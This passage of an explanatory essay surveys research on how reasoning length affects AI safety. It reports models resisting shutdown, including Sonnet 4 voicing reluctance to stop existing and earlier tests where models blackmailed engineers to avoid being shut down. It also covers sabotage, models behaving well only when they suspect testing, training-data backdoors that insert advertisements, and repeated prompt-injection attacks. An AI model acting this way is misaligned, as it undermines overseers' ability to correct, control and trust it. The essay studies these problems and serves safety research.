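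Differences in training may explain why results vary so much. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning adds the most protection to models that already resist attacks fairly well, and that training on attacked data increases the benefit. *Safety Paradox* (2026) found that longer reasoning gave several leading models inconsistent protection against one attack, or made things worse. But at high effort, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b blocked the attack every time. The paper attributes this to OpenAI's training method, which teaches models to reason about safety rules before they answer. The same model became safer with more reasoning in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), where it had to piece together a harmful request from a long text. The gains shrank as effort rose, and some unsafe answers remained.

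The choice of attack also affects the results. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) suggests that studies reporting harm from reasoning often use attacks designed for reasoning models, while studies reporting a benefit use general ones.

Reasoning can also make the outcome of an attack less predictable. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) measured how much of the variation in an agent's response to an injection was already settled when the agent read it. Turning on thinking lowered this share by 0.24 (95% confidence interval: 0.09 to 0.46). An attack that always failed may then sometimes succeed, which helps an attacker who can try repeatedly. Defenders who can compare several runs before acting also benefit, because an attack that always worked may sometimes fail.

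### Asking a model about being switched off

A model's stated goals can also change as it reasons. Gema and colleagues, who wrote the counting questions, also gave their models 15 sets of multiple-choice safety questions. In one question, the model reads that its developers have built a better assistant and decided to unplug the current one, and it has to answer whether it is okay with that. With more reasoning, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for o3 and stayed at 71 to 72% for DeepSeek-R1.

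Without extended reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to reply that it had no feelings about being shut down. With a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens, it often described a reluctance to stop existing, though it also questioned whether this was real or simulated. Most of the other safety tests gave flat or noisy results. Gema and colleagues chose to discuss the shutdown questions because their trends were clear, but with 15 tests and several models, some apparent trends could be due to chance.

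Because the questions stayed the same, the drop is evidence that asking for more reasoning changed Sonnet 4's choices. It does not show that the model had a lasting wish to survive or would act on one. The model had to choose "okay" or "not okay" and could not give an uncertain answer, so a slight change in how it weighs the question can reverse its choice. Hägele and colleagues show one disconnection question on which Sonnet 4 switched between the two options in almost every sample, although they picked it as one of the most variable in the set.

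A model that gives safe-sounding answers may not behave safely. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier tests in which models from several companies took harmful actions in fictional scenarios, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Such tests come closer to measuring behaviour. Repeating them at several reasoning budgets would show whether longer reasoning changes what models do as well as what they say.

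### Consistent or erratic failures?

Sonnet 4's changing answers illustrate the main question of *The Hot Mess of AI*. When a capable AI system fails, will it pursue the wrong goal consistently, or will it behave erratically? Hägele and colleagues split errors into a systematic part (squared bias) and a random part (variance), then calculated

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

The result is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average. The measurements used about 30 samples per question from Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and the safety questions Gema and colleagues had used.

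On questions where models reasoned for longer, random variation made up a larger share of the error. Systematic error also grew, but more slowly. The same happened in software repair as the models took more actions. Difficulty alone doesn't explain this, because longer attempts at the same question were also more erratic. But a larger reasoning budget slightly lowered the random share of the error for every model except Sonnet 4.

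In a blog post about the study, Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of an unintended goal. Their example is an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They don't expect this tendency to protect against badly chosen training goals. If developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model will pursue it more reliably, and bias will account for most of its error.

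The two kinds of failure need different precautions. Repeated tests will usually expose a consistent failure, but voting won't remove it. An erratic failure may not appear in a short test, but comparing several attempts can catch it. Comparing attempts works when the system is answering a question, but often not when it is acting in the world, because nobody can undo a deleted database or a sent email.

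### What the measure leaves out

In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong user RobertM points out that if a model had a tiny bias and a somewhat larger variance, its errors would count as highly incoherent even though it almost never failed. RobertM also argues that most of the experiments found larger models to be at least as coherent as smaller ones, and that none of the experiments justifies predictions about superintelligent systems.

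The measure behaves oddly even in a simple case. Suppose a model sabotages a task in a share q of its runs and otherwise behaves perfectly. Scoring each sabotage as 1 and each good run as 0 gives a total error of q, a squared bias of q² and a variance of q(1 − q), so

error-incoherence = 1 − q

A model that skilfully sabotaged one run in ten would score 0.9, which counts as almost completely incoherent, even though it pursued a clear goal throughout each of those runs. If it sabotaged one run in twenty, the score would rise to 0.95. The measure compares separate attempts, so it doesn't show whether a model is confused within a single attempt.

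In the comments on RobertM's post, one of the researchers agreed that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion and that parts of the researchers' own blog post were sloppy, and revised it. The researcher maintained that larger models do not consistently make more coherent errors and that the link between task length and erratic errors is very robust. In response to the charge that the study ignores deceptive models, the researcher argued that a deceptive model would repeatedly produce the same unwanted outcome, which would show up as bias. But that would happen only if the test provoked the behaviour, and a model that behaved well whenever it suspected it was being tested would produce no errors to analyse.

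*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* gives a different explanation for why answers vary more when the model reasons for longer. Some questions may have only one answer that a short argument can support but several that a long argument can. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, even if long reasoning didn't make the model erratic. Length would still help predict which attempts are unreliable, but this wouldn't show that shortening them would make them more reliable.

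### Low averages and determined attackers

A system that usually resists attacks can still usually fail in some situations. Against GPT-5.6 Terra at high effort, 17.6% of single attempts succeeded. If every situation in the test had been equally vulnerable and the attempts independent, ten attempts would have succeeded about 86% of the time. The actual figure was 43.6%, which suggests that some situations were very vulnerable while others almost never failed. An attacker who can choose the situation will pick a vulnerable one. High effort didn't help in the most vulnerable of the three task groups, which involved the software site GitHub. Single attempts there succeeded 30.6% of the time at low effort and 31.4% at high effort.

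An AI system's safety can depend heavily on the setting in which it operates. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, 200 attempts to breach Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment all failed. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the breach rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Anthropic's additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

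An AI system can pass every test and still be vulnerable. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the ones the model will meet, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be as high as 2.3%. But attackers look for weaknesses rather than choosing scenarios at random. The Go program KataGo beat nearly everyone until researchers trained an opponent specifically to find its weakness.

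### Planning harder for the wrong goal

More planning helps a system achieve whatever goal it has. If the goal is wrong, the extra planning can make the result worse, as it does when a program searches for the highest value of a flawed score.

*Thought-Transfer* (2026) tested whether more thinking makes a model safer when faults have been planted through its training data. One fault made the model insert advertisements. Larger thinking budgets improved the model's scores on ordinary tests, but it still inserted the advertisements about 80% of the time at every budget. Another fault gave the model a mistaken concept. Between 512 and 2,048 thinking tokens, the model began to correct itself and the fault appeared 12% less often, but the fault returned at 4,096 tokens and above.

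OpenAI's results show that extra reasoning can help when a model already has a clear rule, such as to ignore the marked text, but sometimes fails to apply it. The extra reasoning gives the model another chance to apply the rule. It is much less likely to help if the model has learned the wrong rule, because the model will judge its own plans by that rule.

### Testing at several budgets

A safety test run at one reasoning budget may not show how a model behaves at another. If a test of the mistaken concept had stopped at 2,048 tokens, more thinking would have seemed to be removing the concept. Sonnet 4 accepted being switched off in most of its answers when it reasoned briefly, but in fewer than half when it reasoned at length. Gema and colleagues therefore recommend testing models across the full range of reasoning lengths.

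Tests of what a model could do in the wrong hands can also depend on how much time the model is given. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 came close to the more powerful Mythos 5 on two tests of hacking ability with a two-hour budget, but fell behind with six hours. Someone who ran only the two-hour tests could have concluded that the models posed about the same risk.

Lower budgets need testing too, because users often choose them to save money and attackers may find ways to shorten a model's reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found one such attack, which worked well against o1-mini but less well against o1-preview. They note that developers could watch for unusually short reasoning.

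A developer could instead run several models and act only when they agree. This works poorly if the models make the same mistakes, as language models from different companies often do. Running one model at several effort levels has the same weakness. In OpenAI's test with human attackers, 19% to 36% of the attacks that worked at one level also worked at another.

### Reasons for less concern

Hidden weaknesses may be less dangerous in other AI systems than in Go. KataGo's attackers could practise without limit against an unchanging copy, and capturing one ring of stones decided the game. A company that runs its own model can limit repeated attempts, watch for attacks, update the model and require human approval for risky actions. A language model can also read a rule it has never practised and reason about how to apply it, which KataGo can't do. But these differences protect some systems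 more than others. Anyone can download an open model and practise against it without limit, and if an agent can send money or delete files, one failure may be enough to cause harm.

Targeted work can also close gaps quickly. In 2026, Anthropic reduced the success rate of single attacks on computer use from about 18% for Opus 4.6 to 0.4% for Mythos Preview. On a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers' success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, according to The Decoder. These results are much better evidence of progress than a single perfect score because they cover different models and tests. But KataGo also learned to beat the attacks it had trained on, then lost to new ones. The most convincing test would give attackers time to train against the finished model at each effort level that users can choose.

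Lasting blind spots would also limit a dangerous AI system. If it pursued a harmful plan against people's wishes, they might exploit a weakness that its planning could not correct, just as an amateur can beat KataGo with the ring attack. Erratic failures could also ruin a plan that needed hundreds of steps to go right. People cannot count on either as a safeguard, since a system might recover from its mistakes or succeed before anyone found its weakness. Researchers needed a copy of KataGo and thousands of processor-days to find the ring attack before a human could learn to use it.
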